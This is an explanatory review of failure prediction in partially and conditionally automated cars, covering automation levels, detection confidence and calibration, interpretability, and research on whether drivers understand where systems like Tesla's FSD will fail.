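# Predicting when self-driving systems will fail: interpretability, model confidence and what drivers can be told

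## Background: who is driving, and what the car knows about itself

Failure prediction for self-driving systems is the problem of recognizing when an automated car is about to make a dangerous mistake. The owner behind the wheel, a test driver or a remote operator may make the prediction. Software may also make it, because many of the programs that run such a car estimate how likely each of their outputs is to be right. Machine-learning researchers study these estimates, and psychologists study what drivers notice, expect and do. The problem is most pressing in cars that drive themselves but leave a human responsible, because that person has to act in time to prevent a crash.

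### What each level asks of the human

Engineers and regulators sort driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (all driving, everywhere). The definitions come from *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), published jointly by the international standards body ISO and the engineering association SAE. A level describes the role that a system's design gives to the human, regardless of what the human actually does. In the standard's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control manages the speed still has the role of driver.

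At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene at any moment. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor". A document with the same title from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group of carmakers, adds that the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning", so a Level 2 car need not warn the driver that it is about to fail.

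The best-known Level 2 system in late 2026 is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Tesla began sending version 15 to US customers in November, and the driver must still watch the road at all times (*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, 2026). Tesla's marketing gives a different impression. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a Tesla video of a 93-year-old owner who uses the system for road trips and errands, though Tesla warns on its support pages that no feature replaces an attentive driver. Brian White, a trial lawyer, told Osmonbekov that people who rely on the car because of slow reactions or failing sight make a poor backup for it.

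At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself within set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. These conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, weather, speeds and traffic for which engineers designed the system. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, also includes geography and time of day. In practice the conditions have been narrow. BMW's Personal Pilot worked at up to 60 km/h, but not in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain, or in wintry weather below 3°C, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It's Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026). Jacobs writes in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that Mercedes's Drive Pilot, the only Level 3 system that US drivers could get, ran on particular stretches of highway in California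 and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h).

BMW and Mercedes have both stopped selling their Level 3 systems. BMW found too few buyers at €5,110 and replaced the option with a Level 2 system that costs €1,450 on another model. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that the company was still holding back on Level 3 in November 2026, though development continues. Mercedes also switched to a Level 2 system, which works on more kinds of road. NHTSA tells American buyers that every vehicle on sale needs the driver's full attention. Supervised driving therefore looks unlikely to be a brief stage.

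The current example of Level 3 driving is in China. The industry ministry there granted its first conditional approvals in December 2025 and is working on a second batch of pilots, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). The approvals cover two saloons. A Changan may drive itself at up to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing, and an Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives China permit to test Level 3 system*.

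A Level 3 car has to detect when its operating conditions no longer hold. It can then hand control back to a human or reach a safe state on its own, according to safety guidance from the University of York. China's new standard, which applies from July 2027, combines the two. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over within 10 seconds, the car must move out of the way of traffic, stop and switch on its hazard lights, according to *Auto a guida autonoma*, an Italian news report from Rinnovabili. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 therefore shifts most of the job of foreseeing trouble from the human to the software, and the human needs only to respond in time.

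Level 4 removes the human driver within a limited service area, so nobody in the car has to predict when the system will fail. The main US example is Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It operates in 15 US cities (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*, 2026) and provides more than 500,000 paid driverless trips a week (InsideEVs, *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*).

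Takeover is the driver's resumption of control, whether or not the car requested it. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes both kinds during one motorway drive in a large Mercedes with a pre-release Level 2 feature. The car failed to detect a vehicle coming up fast in the left lane and began to move into its path, so the reviewer grabbed the wheel. The account mentions no warning. At other moments, the car suddenly prompted the reviewer to put hands on the wheel when not much was going on. One drive can't show how often either happens, but it does show that a car's requests don't always match the driver's need to act.

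### From a camera image to the steering wheel

Self-driving cars have traditionally been designed as a chain of separate programs. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2017 University of Cambridge paper by McAllister, Gal and colleagues, divides the chain into perception, prediction and decision (more often called planning).

A self-driving car's camera captures a frame of a city street where someone stands at the kerb, half behind a parked van. The frame goes first to the perception system, the software that uses camera, radar or lidar (laser-ranging) data to estimate what the objects around the car are, how far away they are, and where the car itself is. A detection network draws a box around the figure and labels it "pedestrian". The prediction step then estimates where that pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. It can't predict much further ahead because, as McAllister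 and colleagues point out, a lidar reaches about 100 metres, which a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers in about 3.3 seconds. The planning step uses the predicted movements to choose a path and a speed, then converts these into commands for the steering, brakes and motor.

Confidence is a model's numerical estimate of how likely its output is to be right. In this chain, it first appears at detection. For each box, the network computes a raw score for each possible label, then converts the scores to numbers from 0 to 1. For example, the output for the box at the kerb might be "pedestrian, 0.7".

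How a system uses the 0.7 depends on its design. A simple system drops every box that scores below a cut-off, say 0.5, and passes the rest downstream without their scores. The planner therefore receives a pedestrian it can't distinguish from one that scored 0.99. If the box had scored 0.4, the planner would have received an empty kerb, with no sign that someone might be there.

McAllister and colleagues argue that each component should take in the uncertainty of the one before it and pass on its own, rather than passing on only a best guess. In their hypothetical example, an oncoming car is about to turn across the automated car's path at a junction. The perception component detects the car but misses its indicator and that it is in the turning lane. Given only perception's best guess, the prediction component would have no evidence of a turn. If perception passed on probabilities instead,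 the planner would still receive some chance of a turn and could slow the car down. In 2017, McAllister and colleagues knew of no prediction method that took perception's uncertainty as an input, and they expected the computation to be very hard to do in real time.

A driver also learns much less from the 0.7 than they would like, because it is the model's confidence in one label on one box in one frame, not the probability that the car will do something dangerous. An uncertain pedestrian detection far from the car's path is harmless, and a car can crash even when every box scores 0.95.

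### Networks that merge the steps

End-to-end training weakens the divisions between these steps. Engineers train the whole system jointly, from sensor data to driving commands, so that each part learns what is useful for driving. McAllister and colleagues point out that a perception system trained in isolation may put as much effort into outlining the clouds as into identifying the vehicle immediately ahead. But an end-to-end network may not produce any intermediate results that a person can read, such as the box at the kerb or the 0.7. The paper proposes training the network to produce readable auxiliary outputs as well, such as a depth map or a forecast of how other vehicles will move.

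In Tesla's version 15, according to Tesla, the network that drives the car also generates the picture on the centre screen, a realistic video of the surroundings from a virtual camera above the car. Arrows show planned turns, and pins show planned parking spots. The driver can see some of the plan, but not how likely it is to be a good one. Because the same network generates the picture, an object it has missed while driving may well be missing from the screen too.

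### Three ways to go wrong

Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that in several of the crashes NHTSA is investigating, Tesla's system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A car can also misinterpret its surroundings. Tesla warns customers in China that its driver-assistance system may not recognise traffic lights and road signs accurately, according to Global Times' *Tesla to roll out driver-assistance features in China*. McAllister and colleagues cite a fatal case in which a perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky.

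The car can also perceive the scene correctly and choose a bad manoeuvre. One cause is that some systems predict what everyone else will do and only then plan, which treats other people as if they won't react to the car. McAllister and colleagues list merging lanes and four-way stops among the situations where this assumption fails, because drivers there react to one another. A car could label every vehicle in a merge correctly and still move into a gap that was about to close.

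Perception confidence is more useful for predicting some of these failures than others. A misjudged object has a confidence score, which may be low enough to warn of the error. A missed object either has no score or had one so low that the cut-off removed it, so the system has nothing to show the driver. The car can also choose a bad manoeuvre when all its perception scores are high, and to catch that, the system would need a measure of uncertainty about the plan itself.

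These kinds of failure are hard to tell apart. Osmonbekov notes that NHTSA is also investigating Teslas that ran red lights with the system on. A car that never detected the light, a car that classified red as green, and a car that classified red correctly but went anyway would all look the same to a bystander. With an end-to-end network, even the engineers may have trouble telling which of these happened.

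### Understanding, trust and two kinds of calibration

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a system well enough to predict what it will do, including where it will fail. Many authors use the word more loosely. McAllister and colleagues, for example, apply it to anything that gives insight into a car's decisions, such as a heat map of the model's uncertainty, a spoken answer to "why did you turn left?", or an alarm when the car cannot determine what to do. One of their aims is to help passengers trust the car. This can conflict with the aim of predicting failures, since an explanation may reassure a passenger without making the next error easier to foresee.

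Drivers predict failures using a mental model, a working idea of what the system does and of where and why it fails. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of the owner's manual, makes drivers responsible for learning the situations in which the system may not work as expected. It lists ten, including construction zones, debris in the road, multi-lane turns and sharp bends at speed, and warns separately about poor visibility. It also states that the list is "only a fraction" of the possible cases, and that the car can swerve suddenly even when conditions look normal. Drivers are therefore expected to know about failures that Tesla has not been able to list. Tesla also says that version 15 of the software upgrades every part of the driving network, so an owner who had spent a year learning how version 14 behaves can't be sure which of those lessons still hold.

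"Calibration" has two meanings in this field. Model calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 boxes "pedestrian" with a score of 0.7, and people check them by hand. If about 700 contain a pedestrian, the detector is well calibrated at that score. If only 500 do, it is overconfident. Model calibration describes groups of outputs, so even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't show which 300 boxes are wrong.

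Trust calibration is how well a person's reliance on a system matches the system's real ability. A driver who reads messages while a Level 2 car drives through roadworks relies on it too much, and one who brakes whenever the car approaches a bend it handles well relies on it too little. Trust calibration and the calibration of a model's confidence scores don't guarantee each other. A detector's scores may be accurate, but the driver may never see them, or may take 0.7 to mean "safe".

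The safety of a supervised car is therefore limited by how well its mistakes can be predicted, which raises three empirical questions. The first is whether people can predict where an automated car will fail, from experience, instruction or explanation. The second is whether the car's own software can predict this, from its confidence scores or by some other means. The third is whether, when the software can, a confidence display (any signal in the car that shows the driver how confident the system is) can warn the driver early and clearly enough to act.

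## The argument that a supervisor must be able to foresee failures

The case for foreseeable failures rests on five premises about partially automated cars and the people who supervise them:

1. The car sometimes makes a dangerous mistake without warning the driver.
2. The driver then has only a few seconds to prevent a crash.
3. A driver who expects the mistake acts sooner than one who doesn't.
4. Watching the road closely doesn't make up for failing to expect the mistake.
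5. Drivers can come to expect mistakes, if the mistakes follow a pattern that people can learn or if the car signals them in advance.

If all five hold, making failures easier to foresee will prevent some crashes that an attentive but surprised driver would not. The stronger claim, that a supervisor *must* be able to foresee failures, also requires that no other remedy would work as well.

### Mistakes that stay hidden

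Premise 1 needs little defence, since a Level 2 system need not warn the driver before it fails. Research on older kinds of automation helps to explain why failures can be hard to notice. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the people who oversee automated industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a fault by correcting for its effects, so the operator sees nothing wrong until the controller can't correct any further. Similarly, if a car steered increasingly hard against a side wind, the ride would feel normal until the steering reached its limit. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously", even though engineers usually admire a gradual decline in performance. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, also blamed poor feedback, rather than automation itself.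 He argued that the equipment works well in normal conditions but gives its supervisors too little information, so they run into difficulty when a situation exceeds its abilities.

### Two seconds at 70 mph

Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph (31.3 metres per second) with its Level 2 system on. The vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped car 150 metres away, which the system fails to detect. At constant speed, the car will hit the stopped one in 4.8 seconds.

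Under hard braking, at 6 m/s², the car needs 31.3² ÷ (2 × 6), or about 82 metres, to stop. That leaves 68 metres, which the car covers in about 2.2 seconds. In that time the driver has to notice the stopped car, realize that the system isn't going to brake, decide what to do and press the pedal. The driver might have a little longer if an empty lane alongside makes it possible to steer round the stopped car. A driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds stops 21 metres short of it, and one who brakes after 3 seconds hits it at 39 mph.

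A supervising driver has to work out whether the system will brake, which a manual driver never does, and expectation helps most at this step. If the car normally begins to brake for a stopped vehicle at about 120 metres, a driver who trusts it may wait until then to see whether it reacts. The wait takes about one second, or 30 metres, and leaves only 1.2 seconds. A driver who knows that the system tends to miss stationary vehicles has no reason to wait and keeps the full 2.2 seconds. Expectation can also help before the stopped vehicle is visible. If the driver has slowed to 60 mph because queues often form on this stretch, the margin grows to 3.4 seconds.

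By the same arithmetic, foresight matters less when the stopped car comes into view very close or far away. At 100 metres, the driver has 0.6 seconds, and expecting trouble helps only if the driver has already slowed down. At 300 metres, the driver has 7 seconds, and even a surprised driver can probably cope. So premises 2 and 3 should be limited to hazards between these extremes.

### Why watching is not enough

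Bainbridge thought that supervisors couldn't even keep watching. She cited experiments from 1950 in which highly motivated people could not pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. She also objected that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its work. Even an alert operator can't repeat the computer's calculations in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, which she called "an impossible task".

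The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual, even though skills fade without practice. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who hasn't been following the traffic has about two seconds to do the same.

Later experiments weaken the claim about vigilance. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See from the University of Iowa, describes research in which people whose only task was to monitor the automation detected almost all of its failures. People, including experienced pilots, were worse at detecting failures when they also had other tasks. Drivers might therefore supervise quite well if they do nothing else, but a car that steers itself makes it easy to do other things.

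Banks, Eriksson and colleagues filmed 12 people who each drove a Tesla on English public roads for about 40 minutes for *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*. The researchers reminded the drivers that they were responsible for the car, and a safety driver sat beside them. Eleven of the 12 still kept their hands off the wheel for the full minute it took to trigger a warning. They may still have been paying attention. One driver who missed the visual warning for 15 seconds seemed to be watching the world outside the whole time. Four of the 12 were at some point wrong about whether Autopilot was on, which is more troubling because a driver who doesn't know whether the car is steering itself can hardly predict its next steering error. The sample was small, however, and the software was an early version.

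The best evidence for premise 4 comes from the test-track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour, after which the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed even though they were looking at the object. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, but drivers can evidently know that a car may miss things without expecting it to miss the object ahead. The result therefore also counts against an optimistic reading of premise 5.

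### Which failures people can learn to expect

A driver who expected failure everywhere would be no better off, because the automation would then be useless. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named both errors. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate whatever they can without due regard for the effects on human performance, leaving the operator's role as a by-product. This fairly describes the Level 2 driver's job, which is what was left over once the car could steer, brake and accelerate.

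Drivers can avoid both misuse and disuse only if their trust varies with the car's ability. Lee and See's account of this "trust calibration" includes resolution and specificity. Trust has good resolution if it changes a lot when the system's ability changes a lot. It has high specificity if it attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. A driver who trusts the car moderately on every road may have the right level of trust on average but the wrong level almost everywhere, since the car may be excellent on an open motorway and poor in roadworks.

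People can anticipate failures better when faults are regular. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant one, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. If a car always drifted left on worn lane markings, for example, a driver could be ready for it.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how the pattern of a system's errors affects people's ability to learn them. In their game, objects pass along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin recommends whether to label each one defective. The player can accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which supplies the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so players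 could score well only by learning when Marvin was wrong. They hired 25 people online for each version of the game and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players.

In the simplest versions, Marvin was always wrong about one combination of features, such as small circles, and right about everything else. Players improved with practice, but slowly. One player learned to override Marvin on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, learned about those separately, and then made a mistake on another red one. This player needed about 45 rounds to work out that Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour. Scores were lower when Marvin was wrong about two combinations, and they generally fell as the objects had more features.

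Bansal and colleagues then made the errors less consistent. In two versions, Marvin was wrong about 70% or 85% of the objects in its weak spot and never wrong elsewhere. Players still improved, although they found it harder to know when to trust Marvin. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects in the weak spot and 15% of the rest, and the share of players who chose correctly stayed near 50%. The payoffs may partly explain this. Outside the weak spot, accepting Marvin's answer was worth only 1 cent a round on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents in the other versions, so even a player who had worked out the pattern had little reason to accept.

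Tesla's list of weak spots, which warns of sudden swerves in normal conditions, resembles the version of the game that players could hardly learn. Drivers are also in a worse position than Marvin's players, who could take their time and found out after every round whether they had chosen well. Drivers see far fewer failures, and failing to correct one may cause a crash. Premise 5 is therefore the weakest of the five. It is plausible for regular errors, but there is little reason to believe it for scattered ones unless the car gives some signal. The evidence is also thin. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) reports that little research has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect the people who work with the system.

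Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers choose models with simple, consistent errors, which they think can be worth a small loss of accuracy. Lee and See likewise suggest that simpler, less capable automation may sometimes be better because people can understand it. This trade-off is harder to accept in a car than in a game, because the added errors would put people at risk whenever a driver failed to catch them. In earlier work, members of Bansal's group also found that a more accurate software update can make the human and the AI perform worse together if it introduces errors where people had learned to trust the system.

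### Explanations that reassure

Interpretability is the most discussed way of making failures foreseeable, but its advocates often want it for other reasons. McAllister and colleagues hope it will help passengers trust the car, make society comfortable with the technology, help engineers check the model against safety standards, and establish responsibility after an accident. They argue that a car should be able to explain itself because passengers shouldn't have to trust their lives to a black box. They add that interpretability is especially useful when engineers can't test a model on the huge variety of inputs it could meet, as is the case for any car on public roads.

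None of the four goals is to help a supervisor predict the next error. This is understandable, since McAllister and colleagues are writing mainly about fully autonomous cars, whose occupants have nothing to supervise, but it becomes a problem when designers apply the same goals to Level 2. In one of their examples, a passenger asks why the car suddenly moved left, and it answers that it was giving a cyclist on the right more space. The answer may be true and will probably reassure the passenger, but it concerns a cyclist the car detected, whereas a supervisor needs to know when the car will fail to detect one.

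The two aims conflict when an explanation raises trust as much in situations the car handles badly as in those it handles well. Lee and See write that designers should aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". They describe studies in which people relied more on automated cues when the images were more realistic, and pilots were more inclined to follow advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. If the same effect occurs in cars, the realistic video in Tesla's version 15 could make drivers trust the car more without making it more reliable.

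Even when explanations improve results, they may not help people spot the AI's mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, reports that in earlier studies explanations improved joint decisions only where the AI alone outperformed both the human and the best team. In that situation, persuading people to agree with the AI more often will raise the score even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes, which is what a supervising driver is there to do.

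McAllister and colleagues suggest an alarm for when the car can't determine what to do. Such an alarm helps the supervisor, though it may well make passengers less comfortable.

### Other remedies

Some carmakers and researchers would rather work on keeping the driver attentive. An attentive driver has some chance of handling any failure, including one that no engineer has thought of, without needing a theory of how the car works. But 21 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) partly addresses this problem. It used data from 54 of the drivers in those experiments to identify three patterns of behaviour before the obstacle appeared that were associated with crashing, and set out to build an algorithm that predicts who will crash. If this works outside a test track, a car could detect that a driver isn't ready even when their eyes are on the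 road. Another reminder to pay attention is unlikely to be enough, since the drivers in the experiments had already received reminders. The car could instead slow down or tell the driver what to expect, though telling the driver would again depend on foreseeing the failure.

A second proposal is to have the car detect its own limits. Software doesn't get bored, and Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor for rare faults. This proposal is one way of meeting premise 5 more than a rival to the argument, since the car would supply the foresight. But Bainbridge also asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. And whatever causes the car to miss something may also keep it from detecting that it did.

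False alarms are the other difficulty, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose a car gets into trouble in one minute of driving out of 10,000, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but also goes off in 1% of ordinary ones. Over 10,000 minutes it would go off about 101 times, and about 100 of those alarms would be false. Drivers may not tolerate many false alarms. In Banks and colleagues' study, one driver got a collision warning about a car waiting in a turning lane, which a manual driver wouldn't have considered a hazard, and didn't switch Autopilot on again for the rest of the drive.

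The short time available to respond is the best argument for removing the human altogether. Bainbridge wrote that a failure that develops within seconds and without warning requires a reliable automatic response, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. This seems right for a stopped car that appears 100 metres ahead. Waymo already operates without drivers in its service areas, but that doesn't help the owners of supervised cars. de Winter, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, has investigated a different division of labour, in which the human drives and the car takes over only if the driver is distracted. The car then stands by, which machines do better than people, but drivers would lose the relief from driving that they paid for.

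Finally, one could leave interpretability to engineers and accident investigators, who account for two of McAllister and colleagues' four goals. An engineer with the car's records and the right tools can spend a week on a single failure, and one repair can then fix every car in the fleet. A driver with 2.2 seconds can't study a heat map. This position is hard to fault on explanations in an emergency, but it leaves drivers exposed to problems that engineers have found and not yet fixed. Drivers can benefit from what engineers know without seeing inside the network. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. In the example, it would be enough to tell drivers that their car often misses a stopped vehicle when the car in front changes lanes.

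## Whether drivers know where their cars will fail

A driver who has heard that the car often misses stopped vehicles still has to recognize when it is about to miss one. *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) summarizes a 2020 model by Seppelt and Victor that separates these two kinds of knowledge. Drivers start with a general mental model drawn from manuals, marketing and similar sources. It covers the system's purpose and basic rules, but may be too vague to guide them in changing traffic. With use, they develop an applied mental model of how the car behaves in particular situations. The two models can conflict, so a driver may correctly answer on a questionnaire that the car can miss stationary objects but still expect it to brake for one on the road.

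Questionnaires and most interviews measure general knowledge. Researchers come closer to measuring recognition when they show people a video of a driving scene and ask what the car is doing or about to do, although the viewer can't take control of the car. A staged failure in a simulator or on a test track shows whether people act in time, which is what matters for safety. But a driver may also respond late because of inattention or slow reflexes, so the test doesn't measure prediction alone.

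### What drivers believe

Some drivers' beliefs about what a system can do come from its name alone. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit funded by car insurers. Each driver heard the names of two of five Level 2 systems, without the brand or any description, and said which behaviours would be safe while each system was on. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The figure was 33% for ProPilot Assist, 27% for both Super Cruise and Driving Assistant Plus, and 21% for Traffic Jam Assist (Sumagaysay, 2019, *Study: Tesla Autopilot misleading, overestimated more than similar technology*). Six percent thought they could take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems (IIHS, 2019, *New studies highlight driver confusion about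 automated systems*).

Tesla objected that the respondents didn't represent Tesla owners or people who had used Autopilot. The objection is fair, since few respondents had ever driven a car with a Level 2 system. The survey measured first impressions, and people evidently assume that a system called "Autopilot" can do more than one with any of the other names. Respondents could learn little about the actual systems from the names, though. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that didn't warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel, but only just over a quarter of respondents thought it would be safe to do so while using it.

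A survey of owners is a better test. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of Super Cruise, Autopilot or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. It found that 53% of the Super Cruise users, 42% of the Autopilot users and 12% of the ProPILOT users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. ProPILOT ranked last here but second in the names survey, so a name can't be the whole explanation. IIHS suspects that system design and marketing both contribute. Many of these owners had also had to take over suddenly because the automation did something unexpected, but that doesn't seem to have deterred everyone.

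Owning a car with Autopilot doesn't seem to improve people's understanding of the system much. In *Evaluation of Drivers' Mental Model, Trust, and Reliance*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave a questionnaire to 357 owners and 357 non-owners. It covered the conditions in which Autopilot works, how ready the driver's hands and feet should be, and how closely to monitor the system. On average, respondents' understanding was inadequate. Owners trusted Autopilot more than non-owners did but understood it no better, and the people who understood it best trusted it least. Zhang and colleagues attribute the owners' extra trust to owning the car, but people who trust automation may also be more likely to buy it.

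*Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 287 users of driver-assistance systems in China, about half of them Tesla owners. The respondents rated their agreement with 49 statements, such as that the system may have difficulty in construction zones, 23 of which came with photos or videos of the situation. They averaged 68 on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance, 62 on limitations, and 56 on both lane centring and newer functions such as automatic lane changes. Individual scores on limitations ran from 15 to 92. Only 27 people (9%) had what Huang and colleagues considered a relatively strong mental model of adaptive cruise control and lane centring, yet the average respondent rated their own familiarity with the technology at 8.2 out of 10. The sample was 91% male with an average age of 30, so the results don't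 carry over to Chinese drivers in general, though young men who call themselves familiar with the technology are unlikely to know less about it than other drivers.

Carmakers have sold adaptive cruise control for decades, but Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by DeGuzman and Donmez in which 47% of owners still had false beliefs about it. Some thought, for example, that it would have no difficulty approaching a stationary vehicle.

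Scores like these don't show which failures would surprise a driver. For *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?*, Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025) lent a Tesla Model S with an older version of Autopilot to commuters in Iowa for a working week. They then interviewed nine of them, using more concrete questions of the form "What does the car do if ...?" Eight of the nine said drivers shouldn't use the system on ice, mainly because the lane markings would be invisible. The ninth thought the car could probably detect ice and switch the steering off.

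The drivers gave wrong answers about city driving. Only two of the nine knew that the car would not react to roundabouts, intersections or red lights. Two didn't know what it would do, one thought it would manage everything except intersections, and four thought it would deal with all three. Their training hadn't covered these scenarios, and they had used Autopilot only on a divided highway, where it did well, so they had to extrapolate. Nine people are too few for a percentage, and Salehi and colleagues thought their drivers' understanding was good overall. But the drivers who were wrong overestimated the car, which is dangerous because it could drive through a red light.

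It is unclear whether false beliefs affect where people switch the system on. In the first of Novakazi's four studies, an online survey of 2,120 drivers in Germany, Spain, the United States and China, drivers often reported using their systems outside the intended operating conditions. By contrast, IIHS's *Is automation used where it's intended?* (2019) found that volunteers who drove a Range Rover or a Volvo for four weeks mostly used the automation on the roads it was meant for, though some individuals may not have. Records of real driving deserve more weight than recollections in a survey, but volunteers may behave better than usual because they are being studied. Neither method distinguishes drivers who don't know the system's limits from those who know them and use it outside them anyway.

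Novakazi's other three studies help explain where the beliefs come from. One used seven months of data from 132 cars in Gothenburg, followed by interviews with 12 drivers. In the other two, 20 people in the San Francisco area and 16 in Gothenburg rode in cars that offered two levels of automation, while a hidden person simulated the software. People judged a system more capable the less it required of them. This is a bad way to judge Level 2 systems, because a carmaker can let drivers take their hands off the wheel without making the car any better at detecting obstacles. The same tendency might partly explain why users of Super Cruise, a hands-free system, were the most comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

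Adding a second level of automation can confuse drivers further. Many of the 16 drivers in Gothenburg, who had both Level 2 and Level 3, didn't see why there were two modes and wrongly but safely thought they had to supervise the car in both. In *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, a simulator experiment with 48 drivers, Manser, Campbell and colleagues found that mental models were less accurate for a Level 3 system than for a Level 4 one, regardless of how often people had used them. The Level 3 car also had more quirks to learn. It wobbled where lane markings were faint and followed motorcycles too closely, and the Level 4 car did neither.

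### What six months of driving can teach

Zhang and colleagues found that trust in Autopilot tended to rise over the first six months of use and then level off. The best way to find out whether understanding rises too is to follow the same people over time. For *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (2022), the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that American and Canadian motor clubs support, followed 39 drivers who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. The drivers took the same test of their mental model six times in six months.

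Their understanding improved, mostly in knowledge of the system's limitations, but only among drivers with high knowledge. Some drivers with low knowledge scored lower at the end than at the start. The Foundation worried most about a group of low-knowledge drivers who were highly confident in what they knew. After six months, the 39 drivers knew more than people in an earlier study who had received only nominal training, but less than people whom researchers had trained thoroughly.

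Ordinary instruction may not teach drivers where their cars will fail. A 2023 summary from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety compares people with strong and weak understanding of driver assistance. Both groups tended to know the basic functions of adaptive cruise control, but they differed in how well they knew its limitations. The strong group had learned by trial and error and the weak group from the owner's manual. The difference may not be due to how they learned, because the strong group was also six years younger on average, and people who enjoy experimenting with a car probably differ from manual readers in other ways.

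Some evidence suggests that this kind of knowledge helps on the road. Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 simulator experiment by Gaspar and colleagues in which drivers with strong mental models responded faster when adaptive cruise control failed to detect an object ahead. The Foundation's 39 drivers finished with a simulator session that included situations the system couldn't handle, but their test scores didn't predict how they responded. The Foundation attributes this to the small sample, which the pandemic had reduced further, and argues that the combined data from its studies still support the link.

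### Why experience misleads

Failures are rare in any one person's driving. Suppose a car misses one stopped vehicle in every 200, and its owner comes up behind one each week. The chance of seeing no misses in six months is 0.995²⁶, or about 88%, so most owners would have 26 successes and no failures to learn from. This is weak evidence that the car is reliable, since even a car that missed one stopped vehicle in ten would have such a record about 6% of the time, but most owners would naturally conclude from it that their car can handle stopped vehicles.

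Someone with data on failures from many drivers' cars is much better able to predict where a car will fail. *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025) collected a broad range of real-world videos of minor accidents, used a machine-learning model to find out which variables mattered, and identified scenarios that automated driving handled poorly. An owner who sees one or two of these events a year has too few to do the same analysis.

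Failures were still common for early users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving on city streets. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and FSD Beta, as the test version was then called. One doubted that FSD Beta could run for 10 minutes without an intervention, and another had gone about a kilometre at most without one. People with that much practice at catching errors are unlikely to think that the car drives itself. As the software improves, owners see fewer errors to learn from, but each remaining one may be just as dangerous.

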